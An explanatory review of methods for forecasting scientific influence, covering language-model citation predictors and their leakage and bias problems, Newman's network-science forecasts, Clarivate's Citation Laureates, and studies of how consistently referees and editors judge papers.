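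The comparisons came from published papers, and researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to older ones, so a system could score well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also tried the system on 35 ideas that other researchers had tested but never published, and it was right on 63.6% of the comparisons. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

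Choosing between two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals and compared them with the work of human research communities. The proposals matched the ideas those communities pursued at only 18% of the human level. In a blinded review, experts rated the proposals below real papers from 2026, especially on their chances of success, and gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This suggests that the low match was not due to the models finding good directions that people had missed.

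### What a model may already know

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their models' training data may have included information about the later success of prominent papers, which would have inflated the results. Every paper they used was at least ten years old, so their study can't show how well the models would do on new research.

Leakage can occur even if a model doesn't remember citation counts. In *LLM-Metrics*, Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. The models tended to answer more accurately about papers that later had more citations, although the correlation was only 0.15. For the 2024 papers it was 0.19, even though those papers had hardly any citations when the models' training data ended. The models had probably picked up early discussion of the papers or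 the names of well-known authors. A model making a forecast as of the day of publication should not have access to that discussion.

The usual safeguard is to test a model only on papers published after its cut-off date, when its training data ends. Li and Jacobson did this for GPT-4o and Hermes 3. Wen and colleagues required at least one idea in each test pair to be newer than GPT-4.1's cut-off and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. Tong and colleagues tested their models on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-30B's score from 71.7% to 83.1%. It still helped when they used only papers published after the original models' release, so memory of those papers cannot explain the improvement.

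This safeguard limits how many years of citations a test can use. In December 2026, five-year citation counts exist only for papers from 2021 or earlier, so a clean test would need a model whose training data ended by 2021. Such a model would be far weaker than current ones. Testing a current model means using recent papers with only a year or two of citations, which leaves out work that the field recognises late.

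LLM4Impact tests its citation forecasts on papers from 2018–2020, but its underlying language model dates from 2024. It argues against leakage on the grounds that off-the-shelf language models, with no further training, scored poorly. The largest was typically wrong by a factor of about eight. Yet that model had an AUC of 0.68 at identifying which papers would be cited within their first few months, compared with 0.77 for LLM4Impact. Much of the off-the-shelf model's error therefore came from giving numbers on the wrong scale, so it may still have remembered which papers did well.

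MIRAI may have a milder version of the problem. Its embedding model dates from 2025, so the embedding of a 2021 or 2024 paper could reflect later events. Li and Jacobson applied the cut-off to MIRAI's citation data and to the two methods it was compared with, but not to the embedding model. This may have given MIRAI a small advantage.

### Changing the author, the venue or the wording

LLM4Impact tested which information models' predictions depend on by changing one detail at a time in 20 computer science papers. Changing the venue moved the predictions most, and changing the authors had a much smaller effect. The effects of changing the publication year or removing highly cited references varied from model to model.

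They also altered the abstracts. Shuffling the sentences lowered the five-year forecast by only about one citation on average, while cutting the abstract to its first sentence lowered it by 48 and replacing it with generic text lowered it by 59. The system evidently uses what an abstract says as well as the details around it, although 20 papers from one field are a small sample.

Tong and colleagues checked whether their models had simply learned which authors and institutions attract citations. Fine-tuning still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on 541 pairs matched by author and institution and 245 matched by topic. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and their system's accuracy held up. However, the system slightly favored longer descriptions.

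Other models do respond to prestige. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower quality scores when they appeared to come from less prestigious institutions. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is for. A famous institution or journal brings a paper more readers, so its name can help forecast citations, but the name should not affect a judgment of the paper's quality.

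In their own study, Kousha and Thelwall examined the wording of abstracts from 99,245 journal articles that UK universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of research quality, in 2021. They compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal a claim of novelty, such as "a novel approach", and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts. ChatGPT models had scored every article from its title and abstract on the REF's scale of one to four stars.

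Articles with a novelty phrase scored 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher on average in all four broad subject groups. The gap was widest for originality, at 0.07 to 0.13 stars. In health and life sciences, articles with these phrases scored 0.12 stars higher for originality but almost no higher for rigour.

Kousha and Thelwall do not conclude that the phrases caused the higher scores. Researchers with original findings have good reason to call them novel, so ChatGPT may have been responding to real originality. To separate these explanations, Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's rankings with REF results. They found that ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases relatively higher than the REF did in 33 of 34 subject areas. But the REF had deleted its scores for individual articles, so they used each department's average. A department with unusually original articles, or one that trains its staff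 to write confident abstracts, could produce the same pattern.

Experiments in which researchers rewrite papers provide better evidence that wording affects scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which researchers made the novelty claims in 120 conference submissions bolder or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally scored the bolder versions higher and the cautious versions lower, though the size of the effect varied between models. In another experiment, on 640 manuscripts, repeatedly paraphrasing only the abstract raised the scores that three models gave to the full papers.

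Most of these experiments used machine-learning papers and measured AI review scores rather than citation forecasts. Still, authors control their abstracts and could rewrite them to improve any forecast based on them.

### Judging quality and forecasting impact

A model that agrees with experts about which papers are good can still be poor at predicting which will be influential. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on biomedical articles from H1 Connect, where invited experts recommend published work. The models had to separate 4,994 articles with at least three recommendations from 4,538 with none. The unrecommended articles came from the same journal issues as recommended ones, so the journal's name was little help in telling them apart.

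The best fine-tuned model was right more than 80% of the time. But when the researchers asked models to sort recommended articles into good, very good and exceptional, accuracy stayed below 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. The rank correlation between these ratings and citation measures reached only 0.45. The models could do a rough first sort but were poor at identifying the best work.

Even the rough sort would be less useful in practice, because over half of the test articles had recommendations. If only 1% of a journal's articles deserved attention, and a model correctly classified 80% of those and 80% of the rest, about 4% of the articles it selected would deserve attention.

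*TIGER* (2026) trained separate models on the ratings that two doctoral researchers each gave to 2,000 research ideas. Such a model can help its user find appealing ideas, but its accuracy measures agreement with that person. The ideas had no later outcomes to check either researcher's judgment against.

Judgments of quality and forecasts of citations overlap. Tong and colleagues trained their models on citations, but the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B also picked the paper with better conference reviews in 88.5% of pairs. Li and Jacobson found less agreement when they used MIRAI to choose the most promising of 32 computer-generated research ideas and had Claude Haiku 4.5 make a similar choice. GPT-5.4 compared the selections and preferred Claude's in 62% of trials and MIRAI's in 22%, and rated the rest as ties. MIRAI's selections scored higher than randomly chosen ideas on significance and clarity,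 but no higher on novelty or technical soundness.

GPT-5.4's preference for Claude's ideas doesn't show that they would be more influential, since language models may favor similar ideas and nobody has carried these out. A good abstract also doesn't show that a finding is true. Kousha and Thelwall cite work in which ChatGPT's reports on retracted articles did not mention the retractions or the problems behind them.

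### When publishing habits change

A predictor trained on older papers depends on the link between text and citations staying the same. arXiv took eight years to grow from one million papers to two million and only four more to reach three million, with much of the growth in computer science. MIRAI's accuracy was fairly stable for papers published up to 2019 but declined for those from 2020 to 2023. Li and Jacobson attribute the decline to this change in the mix of papers.

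LLM4Impact also did worse on newer papers. Its typical error rose from a factor of 2.0 for papers from the training years to 2.2 for those from 2018–2020. The median citation count after five years had also risen, from five to six. Older systems may store a separate adjustment for each publication year, so they have no learned adjustment for years outside their training data. LLM4Impact instead uses a continuous function of time, so it can project earlier trends forward but can't predict a break in them.

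The most affected fields differ between the two systems. LLM4Impact's error increased most in computer science, but MIRAI's accuracy on computer science papers was stable, and its decline came from physics and mathematics. One likely reason is that the systems use different measures. If every computer science paper starts to attract twice as many citations, forecasts of citation counts will be too low, but a ranking of the papers could still be correct. A forecaster who only needs to rank papers within a field is therefore less affected by this kind of change.

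Changes in topic can also upset rankings. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on research which found that AI's share of computer science papers grew from about 40% to more than 55% between 2017 and 2025, and that attention became more concentrated on a few subjects. A predictor trained during such a boom learns to favour the booming topics and may keep favouring them after researchers move on. AI-written text is another problem. If clear, confident abstracts were once a sign of careful authors, they will be a weaker sign when any author can produce one in seconds.

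Frequent retraining helps, but five-year outcomes always come from papers at least five years old. MIRAI also learns from one-year outcomes, which are more recent but a noisier guide to lasting influence.

### Forecasts still waiting for their outcomes

In nearly all of these tests, including those on papers published after a model's cut-off, the outcomes already existed when the researchers ran the models.

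The clearest prospective forecasts are two lists that Li and Jacobson published in June 2026. Both draw on all arXiv papers from April 10, 2025 to April 9, 2026. One lists the 20 papers that MIRAI predicts will have the most citations after five years, and the other lists the 20 it predicts will have the highest PageRank. Twelve papers are on both lists, so there are 28 different papers. The outcomes will be known between April 2030 and April 2031.

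All 28 papers are about AI, and many are technical reports on well-known models, including Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The reports' titles name the models, so the embeddings may reflect the fame of the companies behind them. Some of the papers had been public for about a year when MIRAI ranked them, long enough to attract many citations. A reader who followed AI news could have identified several of them as influential without MIRAI.

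Li and Jacobson did not say what would count as success for a paper, or how many of the papers must succeed for the forecast to be good. As with DELPHI's list, a useful check would need a baseline based on early citations, such as the 20 papers that had the most citations in April 2026. It would also compare each listed paper with others from the same field and month, to show whether MIRAI can do more than identify a popular field. Li and Jacobson have put the five-year citation model on a public website, so anyone can record a forecast for a new paper on the day it appears. A forecast made in December 2026 could be checked in December 2031.

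## Forecasts published in advance and checked years later

Two forecasts that named papers or people are now old enough to check. One is a physicist's selection of papers from a young field, and the other is a company's annual list of researchers who deserve a Nobel Prize.

### Newman's network-science forecast

Because Price's model favours a field's first papers whatever they contain, Newman looked for papers that had done much better than others of the same age. In 2008 he gave each of the 2,407 papers in his network-science collection a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which its citations exceeded the average for its date:

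z = (citations − average for papers of similar date) ÷ standard deviation for those papers

Newman dated papers by their order of publication, not by the calendar. A paper with 64 citations scores 6 if the papers around it in that order average 10 citations with a standard deviation of 9.

This allows a recent paper with few citations to outrank a famous old one. A 2006 paper by Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues on the evolution of cooperation had 63 citations but scored 7.2, slightly more than the most cited paper in the collection, which had 2,623 citations. On this basis, Newman wrote that one might "tentatively predict" that this paper and others like it would prove influential. He set no date or threshold for success.

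Five years later, Newman counted the citations again in *Prediction of highly cited papers* (2013). The Ohtsuki paper had 437. Under Price's model, the field's growth to 6,976 papers would have brought it to only about 150.

Newman's main comparison used the 50 papers with the highest scores in 2008, leaving out any that had fewer than five citations at the time:

| Group | Median citations gained, 2008–2013 | Median growth (2013 count ÷ 2008 count) |
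|---|---|---|
| All 2,407 papers | 10 | 2.00 |
| 50 papers with the highest z-scores | 238 | 5.24 |
| 50 papers with the most citations in 2008 | 376 | 2.48 |
| Random sets of 50 with the same total citations as the high scorers | 15.7 | 2.23 |

The papers with high z-scores gained far more citations than the average paper, but the papers that already had the most citations gained even more. Existing citation counts were therefore better than z-scores for predicting which papers would gain the most new citations. Newman's method did better only at finding papers whose citations would grow the most relative to their starting count. He says this was its purpose, since anyone can find papers that are already famous.

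### How much the z-score added

The last row of the table shows Newman's attempt to remove the effect of a head start in citations. He drew 100 random sets of 50 papers, each set having the same total citations as the high scorers (10,356). The high scorers' median gain was 15 times that of these control groups, a figure featured prominently in the paper's abstract.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because matching the sets on total citations does not match their typical papers. Two papers in the collection had about 2,600 citations each, so a random set could reach the total with a few very highly cited papers and many that had almost no citations. The medians suggest that this happened. A control paper with the median gain of 16 citations and the median growth factor of 2.23 would have started with about 13 citations, compared with about 56 for a high scorer with the median gain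 of 238 and growth factor of 5.24. These figures are rough, since the median gain and the median growth may belong to different papers, but the typical high scorer clearly had a large head start.

Growth is a better measure. The high scorers gained about 4.2 new citations for each one they already had, while the control papers gained about 1.2. The high scorers' advantage was therefore about three and a half times rather than fifteen, which is still much too large to be luck.

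The advantage may not be specific to z-scores. A z-score depends only on a paper's citations and its date, so a high one means the paper has been collecting citations unusually fast. Ranking papers by citations per year, or by citations in the past twelve months, uses much the same information and might have worked as well. Newman didn't test either rule, or the journal's reputation as a predictor. Of the 20 high-scoring papers he listed by name, 13 had appeared in *Nature*, *Science* or the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

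By 2013, 19 of those 20 papers were in the top 10% of the enlarged collection and 12 were in the top 1%. This was an easy standard, because about two thirds of the papers in the enlarged collection appeared after the forecast and so had less time to attract citations.

There is a good statistical reason to exclude papers with fewer than five citations. Almost none of the newest papers had been cited, so a single citation could produce a very high score. Three papers from 2008 with one citation each scored 6.245, which is exactly what one citation earns if one paper in 40 has a citation and the other 39 have none. But the forecasts for papers with so few citations also came closest to early detection. Newman's list of 20 included five such papers, and they did well. One went from a single citation in 2008 to 255 by 2013, and the other four had between 29 and 129 by then. Five papers are too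 few to establish how reliable such early signals are.

Newman also worked in the field he studied. He chose it partly for that reason and partly because it had a clear starting date, which the method needs. Several of his own papers scored very highly, and he left most of them off the printed list "out of modesty", but he appears to have kept them in the averages. He does not mention removing self-citations, so citations from his own later papers may have helped some of his picks.

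The forecast probably had little effect on the outcome, because the 2008 article drew attention to only a few papers. But Newman chose the details of the check after the fact, including the number of papers and the five-citation minimum. The calculation also seems to have changed slightly, since the Ohtsuki paper's score is 7.2 in the 2008 article and 6.6 in the 2013 one. None of this is likely to have produced the result, but a forecast with its scoring rules fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

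The result also comes from one field during a boom. The collection nearly tripled in five years, so there were many new papers to cite the promising ones. Early momentum might have been a weaker predictor in a field that had stopped growing.

### The 2013 predictions

Newman then applied the method to the larger collection and listed 20 papers that he expected to receive substantially more citations "over the next few years" than others in the field with similar counts. He highlighted two of the highest-scoring papers, one from 2010 on networks that depend on each other and one from 2011 on how to control a network.

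This list was less adventurous than the first. All but one of its papers already had more than 100 citations, and it again included the two most famous papers in the field. At least one pick, the 2008 paper by Vincent Blondel and colleagues on finding communities in large networks, has done extremely well. It had 287 citations in 2013, and its method has since become one of the most widely used in network science. But one success picked out in hindsight doesn't show how good the whole list was. A proper check would compare all 20 papers with others that had similar citation counts in 2013, using the 13 years of citations since then.

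### Clarivate's Citation Laureates

Newman was himself the subject of a forecast in 2021, when Clarivate, which owns the large citation database Web of Science, named him a Citation Laureate in physics. The programme has recognised researchers as "of Nobel class" since 2002. The lists cover medicine, physics, chemistry and economics, and usually come out a few weeks before the Nobel announcements.

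According to Clarivate's *Citation Laureates 2025* (2025), analysts start with the roughly 11,300 papers, out of 64 million published since 1970, that have more than 2,000 citations. They then use their judgment rather than a formula, considering how novel and useful the work is, whether its authors have won other awards, and whether it resembles work that has won Nobel Prizes before.

It is unclear whether the picks are meant as forecasts. The same page says the programme does not aim to predict who will win in a specific year, but Clarivate's *Recognizing Nobel-Class Research* (2025) advertises "a strong track record of predicting Nobel success". Because the picks have no date, none can be counted as wrong while the researcher is alive.

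Research Information's *Clarivate names 22 Citation Laureates for 2026* (2026) reported 89 Nobel winners among Clarivate's Citation Laureates just before the latest prizes. Clarivate had named 487 people by then. In October 2026, six people shared the three science prizes (Laboratory News, *Nobel Prizes 2026 science winners named*, 2026), and Robert Hall and Michael Woodford shared the economics prize (Brown, *Two U.S. professors win Nobel prize in economics*, 2026). Three of these eight winners were Citation Laureates: Hall, Woodford and the neuroscientist Karl Deisseroth. They brought the total to 92 of 487, or 19%.

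### Counting by year of naming

The 19% figure mixes people who have waited more than 20 years with people whom Clarivate named in September 2026. Sorting the yearly lists by date of naming separates them:

| Named in | Number named | Won by October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 53 | 18 | 34% |
| 2007–2011 | 107 | 35 | 33% |
| 2012–2016 | 118 | 25 | 21% |
| 2017–2021 | 98 | 7 | 7% |
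| 2022–2026 | 109 | 7 | 6% |

The rows add up to 485 because public copies of the lists differ slightly from Clarivate's total. About a third of the people named by 2011 have won. The lower shares in later rows mostly reflect the shorter time those people have had to win, so they don't show that Clarivate's choices have got worse.

Counting only wins within ten years of being named makes the earlier and later groups easier to compare. Of the 252 people named from 2006 to 2016, 54 (21%) won in that time. The share was 24% for those named in 2006–2011 and 19% for those named in 2012–2016, a difference that could easily be chance.

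Some people on the lists will never win, because the Nobel committees do not choose people who have died. At least 22 of the 160 researchers named by 2011 have died without a prize, and about 85 are still waiting for one. Counting the deaths as failures is correct if the forecast was that the person would win, but harsh if the claim was that their work deserved a prize.

Actu Alt Plus' *Pronostics Nobel* (2026) found a median wait of eight years between naming and prize for the 30 Citation Laureates who won between 2021 and 2025. Waits ranged from zero, for people who won within weeks, to 16 years for Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun, whom the programme named in 2008 for discovering microRNAs. These figures cover only winners, so they understate how long a newly named researcher should expect to wait. Most of the people named before 2012 still have no prize, so the median person on the lists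 will either wait longer than the programme has existed or never win.

About six people on the lists won per year from 2021 to 2025, and more than 300 living candidates have not won, so the average candidate's chance is roughly 2% a year.

### Right discovery, wrong people

The lists do better on recall than on precision. From 2021 to 2026, 59 people won one of the four prizes, and 33 of them (56%) were already Citation Laureates. This is impressive for a field as large as science, although the list grows by about 20 names a year and never drops anyone, so it will include more winners as time passes.

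Scoring by person also hides some of the programme's skill at picking discoveries. The 2026 medicine prize rewarded optogenetics, a way of switching nerve cells on and off with light. *2026 Nobel Prizes* (Hatton, 2026) describes how Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel discovered a light-sensitive protein in green algae and Deisseroth put its gene into nerve cells. All three shared the prize. The programme had picked optogenetics seven years earlier, in 2019, but it named Ernst Bamberg, Deisseroth and Gero Miesenböck, and only Deisseroth won. The same thing happened in 2025 with a type of immune cell that restrains other immune cells. One of the three researchers the programme had named for that work in 2015 shared the prize with two people it had not named.

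A Nobel Prize can go to at most three people, so some of these misses reflect that limit rather than a mistake about the science. Scoring the lists by topic is more useful for learning which discoveries will last, but decisions about whom to hire or fund require scores by person.

Winners who share a prize are not independent successes either. In 2024, three Citation Laureates shared a prize for work on protein structure, so the programme gained three winners from one correct judgment. Its success rate is therefore more uncertain than a count of 92 suggests.

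The rate also varies by field. About 26% of those named in economics have won, compared with 18% in physics, 17% in chemistry and 15% in medicine. Economics winners may be easier to predict because fewer specialities compete for the prize.

Prizes for work by large collaborations may be harder to predict from citations. Francis Halzen won the 2026 physics prize for work that led to a neutrino detector buried in Antarctic ice, an idea that Hatton dates to 1988. The programme had never named him. Papers from projects like this often have hundreds of authors, so citation counts are little help in identifying who deserves the credit.

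### What Clarivate should have to beat

Clarivate's 19% success rate is more fairly compared with the share of Nobel winners among researchers behind papers with more than 2,000 citations, because Clarivate chooses from that pool. The rate is far higher than the share among all working scientists, but that comparison is not informative, since nobody would pick Nobel candidates at random from millions of people.

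Clarivate reports the number of these papers but not how many researchers wrote them, and its lift over the base rate depends heavily on the number of researchers. If 3,000 researchers wrote the papers and 150 of them have won a Nobel Prize since 2002, the base rate would be 5% and Clarivate's lift about 4. If the same 150 winners came from a pool of only 1,000, the base rate would be 15% and the lift about 1.3.

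A stronger test would compare Clarivate's lists with a simple rule, such as picking the most cited researchers in each speciality or people who have already won a major prize that often comes before a Nobel. Clarivate's analysts take other awards into account, so some of their success may reflect the judgement of the committees that gave those awards. To measure how much the citations add, someone would need to compare Clarivate's list with a list of prizewinners drawn up for the same year, with the same number of names, and follow both for the same time.

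The threshold of 2,000 citations also means that the list does little to detect influential work early. By the time a paper reaches it, most specialists already know that the work matters. The 2026 list included three researchers for discoveries behind GLP-1 drugs, which millions of people were already taking for diabetes and obesity. Some researchers win the prize soon after they are named, as Woodford did 25 days after Clarivate named him on 17 September 2026.

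Such late picks can't have caused the prizes they predicted, because nominations for each year's science prizes close at the end of January. When people win years after Clarivate names them, the announcement may have influenced nominators, but probably only slightly, since these researchers were already well known.

A Citation Laureate forecast therefore mainly predicts how a committee will divide recognition among discoveries whose importance is already settled. Newman's typical pick, with about 56 citations, was at a much earlier stage. The two sets of forecasts predict different things, so the success rate of one is weak evidence about the other.

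### Annual breakthrough lists

Magazine editors choose much sooner. *Science* names a Breakthrough of the Year every December, often for work that appeared in the previous twelve months. The magazine presents this as an honour rather than a forecast, but its choices can be checked against later prizes.

For the ten years from 2012 to 2021, a rough comparison looks very good. Six of the ten breakthroughs match a later Nobel Prize:

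| Breakthrough of the Year | Related Nobel Prize |
|---|---|
| Higgs boson (2012) | Physics, 2013 |
| Cancer immunotherapy (2013) | Medicine, 2018 |
| CRISPR gene editing (2015) | Chemistry, 2020 |
| Gravitational waves (2016) | Physics, 2017 |
| COVID-19 vaccines (2020) | Medicine, 2023 |
| Prediction of protein structures (2021) | Chemistry, 2024 |

The other four were a comet mission, a collision between neutron stars, methods for following development cell by cell, and the first image of a black hole.

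This tally counts any prize for related work. The 2013 physics prize went to theorists for ideas from 1964, not to the teams that found the particle in 2012. The 2023 medicine prize rewarded research on messenger RNA that began long before the pandemic. Counting only prizes for the same work that the editors honoured would give a lower score. With only ten picks, changing the verdict on two moves the success rate by 20 percentage points.

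Most of these results were also world news when the editors chose them. Physicists had searched for the Higgs boson for decades and expected its discovery to lead to a prize. The editors' success shows that they recognise major science, but not that they see its importance before others do.

*Science* also names several runners-up each year, and these are a natural comparison group. They were prominent enough for the editors to consider, so they are a much harder baseline to beat than ordinary papers. If the winners went on to more prizes or wider use than the runners-up, the editors' final choice would help predict later influence. The comparison would still not separate the editors' judgment from the effect of publicity, since the winner gets the cover and most of the attention.

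Lists of promising technologies are harder to score. *MIT Technology Review* has published one almost every year since 2001, and its picks have included both products close to sale and ideas still in the laboratory. A reader could count a technology as a success when a company first sells it, when millions of people use it, or when it makes a profit. These milestones can be decades apart, and a technology can reach the first without reaching the others.

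### Why forecasts are seldom checked

The wait is a bigger obstacle to checking forecasts than the work of counting citations, which takes an afternoon for a few dozen papers. Newman checked after five years, and a Nobel forecast typically needs more than eight. By then the forecasting method may be obsolete, as may happen with DELPHI.

Forecasters usually have the most reason to check their own forecasts, and also the most to lose from a bad result. Newman scored his own forecast, and Clarivate keeps its own count of winners. Outsiders get little credit for scoring someone else's old list, because journals prefer new methods to follow-ups.

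The published checks are therefore a biased sample. Suppose 20 teams with no forecasting skill each published a list and later compared it with a control group. On average, one list would beat its controls at the usual 5% significance level. If only that team wrote up its result, readers would see one success and no failures. Newman's advantage is too large to explain this way, but his result may still be better than other fields would have produced.

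Missing records are another obstacle. A list of names shows what the forecaster picked, but scoring the forecast fairly also requires knowing which papers or people the forecaster passed over and their citation counts on the day of the forecast. Databases add old papers and correct errors, so a later search may not reproduce those counts. Newman could make his comparison because he still had the 2008 figures for all 2,407 papers. Clarivate's lists are public and dated, so anyone can count how many people on them won, but nobody outside the company can compare those people with the candidates its analysts considered and left out.

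## Judgments of referees, prize committees and grant panels

Clarivate's analysts and magazine editors mostly choose work that has already attracted notice. Referees, the experts who advise journals, conferences and funders on what to accept, usually see work earlier. These organisations also keep records of what they reject, so researchers can compare accepted and rejected work, which they can't do with only a list of winners.

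Referees, prize committees and grant panels rarely judge research only on its likely influence. A referee may care mainly about whether the methods and evidence support the conclusions, and a paper can meet that standard but interest very few people. When a panel's verdicts match later citations poorly, the panel may have judged badly or may have been judging something other than influence.

### Two committees for the same papers

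Machine-learning researchers publish much of their best work at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS), which selects papers by peer review. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the selection, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked independently. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of these papers.

That sounds tolerable until one considers how few papers the conference accepts. Two committees that each reject three quarters of what they see will agree most of the time even if they choose at random. A commentary in Communications of the ACM therefore proposed a different measure, which it called arbitrariness: the chance that a second committee would reject a paper the first had accepted. If both committees accept the same share of papers, then

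arbitrariness = disagreement rate ÷ (2 × acceptance rate)

The commentary used an acceptance rate of 22% and estimated that about 60% of the papers accepted by one committee would be rejected by the other. Each committee actually accepted about 26% of the duplicated papers, which lowers the estimate to 50%. Random choices at that rate would give 74%, so the committees were more consistent than a lottery.

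Low arbitrariness is not a goal in itself. As the commentary points out, a conference could eliminate arbitrariness by accepting every paper that has a certain code computed from its file. Both committees would then make identical but worthless choices.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had about five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports that two committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers, compared with 35.1% expected by chance, and that 50.6% of accepted papers would have been rejected by the other committee. The process had not become more arbitrary as the conference grew. But when the committees chose accepted papers for talks and other special attention, they agreed little more often than chance would predict. The study also estimated that a more selective conference would be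 more arbitrary, which suggests that experts would struggle to agree on a short list of the very best work.

The 2021 sample may have been slightly unusual. NeurIPS reported that the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers and 25.8% of the others, possibly because authors behaved differently when they had two sets of reviews to answer.

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked at why the committees had disagreed. They estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective, meaning that it reflected the reviewer and not the paper. Averaging several reviews reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With three independent reviewers, the subjective part of the variation shrinks to a third of its size, so the average scores from two panels would have a correlation of

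0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75

If each panel accepted its top quarter of papers, it would reject about 36% of the papers the other accepted. The actual figure was higher, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another during discussion.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked the scores against citations and found no correlation among accepted papers. They then traced rejected papers to where they eventually appeared, and found that those with better scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

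### How selection weakens a correlation

Part of that contrast would have appeared even if the reviewers were equally good at judging strong and weak papers. The cause is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study covers only a narrow band of scores. Ten invented papers show how it works:

| Paper | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
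| Referees' score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Later citations | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

The correlation between score and citations is 0.80 across all ten papers. If a journal publishes only the four papers with the highest scores, a researcher who studies only the published papers will find a correlation of 0.31. The referees' errors are about as large as before, but the scores of these four papers differ less, so the errors obscure more of the relationship.

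*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives the example of a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed to predict who would complete pilot training. Its correlation with success was 0.64 when applicants could train whatever their score, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

For a roughly linear relationship, the size of the effect is

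restricted correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation across everyone and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation in the whole. If scores follow a bell curve, u is about 0.49 for the top quarter and 0.73 for the other three quarters. A correlation of 0.30 across all NeurIPS submissions would then fall to 0.15 among the accepted papers and 0.22 among the rejected ones.

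Range restriction should therefore weaken the link among accepted papers, but not eliminate it. With about 400 accepted papers, a correlation of 0.15 would probably have shown up. The link among rejected papers may also look stronger than it was, since the better ones may have been published in better-known journals and conferences, where more people would see and cite them.

### Highly cited papers that journals turned down

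Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them. Other journals published 757, and the remaining 189 disappeared or changed beyond recognition. The three journals had rejected the 14 papers that later received the most citations. Of the top 15, 12 had received a desk rejection, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to referees.

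The three journals accepted one of the top 15 papers, about as many as random choice would have caught, since they accepted only 7.6% of the manuscripts that were eventually published anywhere. The finding drew attention because it seemed to show a spectacular failure, but it gives no sign that the journals did better or worse than chance at the very top. Fifteen papers are too few to rule out some skill. The 95% interval for recall runs from 1% to 30%, and the upper end would be about four times the random rate.

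Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that among 89 manuscripts that the journals reviewed and then rejected, those with better first reviews tended to receive more citations, although the correlation was weak. Among the 40 that the journals reviewed and accepted, the correlation was too weak to distinguish from noise, as expected given range restriction and the small sample. Mistaken rejections also did limited damage, since none of the highly cited rejected papers took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere.

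Some of the rejections may have been justified. An editor whose readers are practising doctors has good reason to reject an excellent laboratory study that those doctors could not use, even if many biologists will cite it.

Schroter, Weber and colleagues later avoided this ambiguity by asking editors at *The BMJ* for actual forecasts. In *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts Submitted*, ten editors predicted how many citations each of 530 manuscripts would get in its year of publication and the year after. They recorded their forecasts in 2015 and 2016, before they met to discuss the manuscripts, and chose among four categories: none, fewer than 10, 10 to 17, and more than 17.

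The editors picked the right category for between 31% and 54% of manuscripts. Of the published papers, 57% received zero to nine citations. Forecasting "fewer than 10" for every manuscript would have been about as accurate as the best editor and more accurate than most.

Schroter and colleagues also measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

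Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The editors' values ranged from 0.02 to 0.27. Reviewers also agree little with one another. For 2,264 manuscripts at a general medicine journal, their kappa for whether to recommend rejection was 0.11.

The editors' task was harder than it looks because an initial screening had already removed the obvious failures, and because their own decisions affected how often a paper was cited. A paper in *The BMJ* reaches more readers than the same paper in a specialist journal. Accepted manuscripts received a median of 12 citations and rejected ones 5, but the study can't show how much of that gap came from the choice of journal.

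Economics offers a broader test, because economists usually post drafts online and a rejected paper can collect citations without appearing in a journal. In *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) linked about 30,000 submissions at four leading economics journals to their later citations. Papers that every referee rated "revise and resubmit" received, on average, many times as many citations as papers that every referee rated "definitely reject". This relationship is much stronger than the one found in medicine, partly because the data include weak papers as well as good ones.

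The editors' own judgments also predicted citations. Papers they sent to referees and then rejected received about 80% more citations than papers they rejected immediately. None of these papers appeared in the journal, so publication there can't explain the gap. The editors' private opinions, beyond what the referees advised, had a correlation of about 0.2 with later citations.

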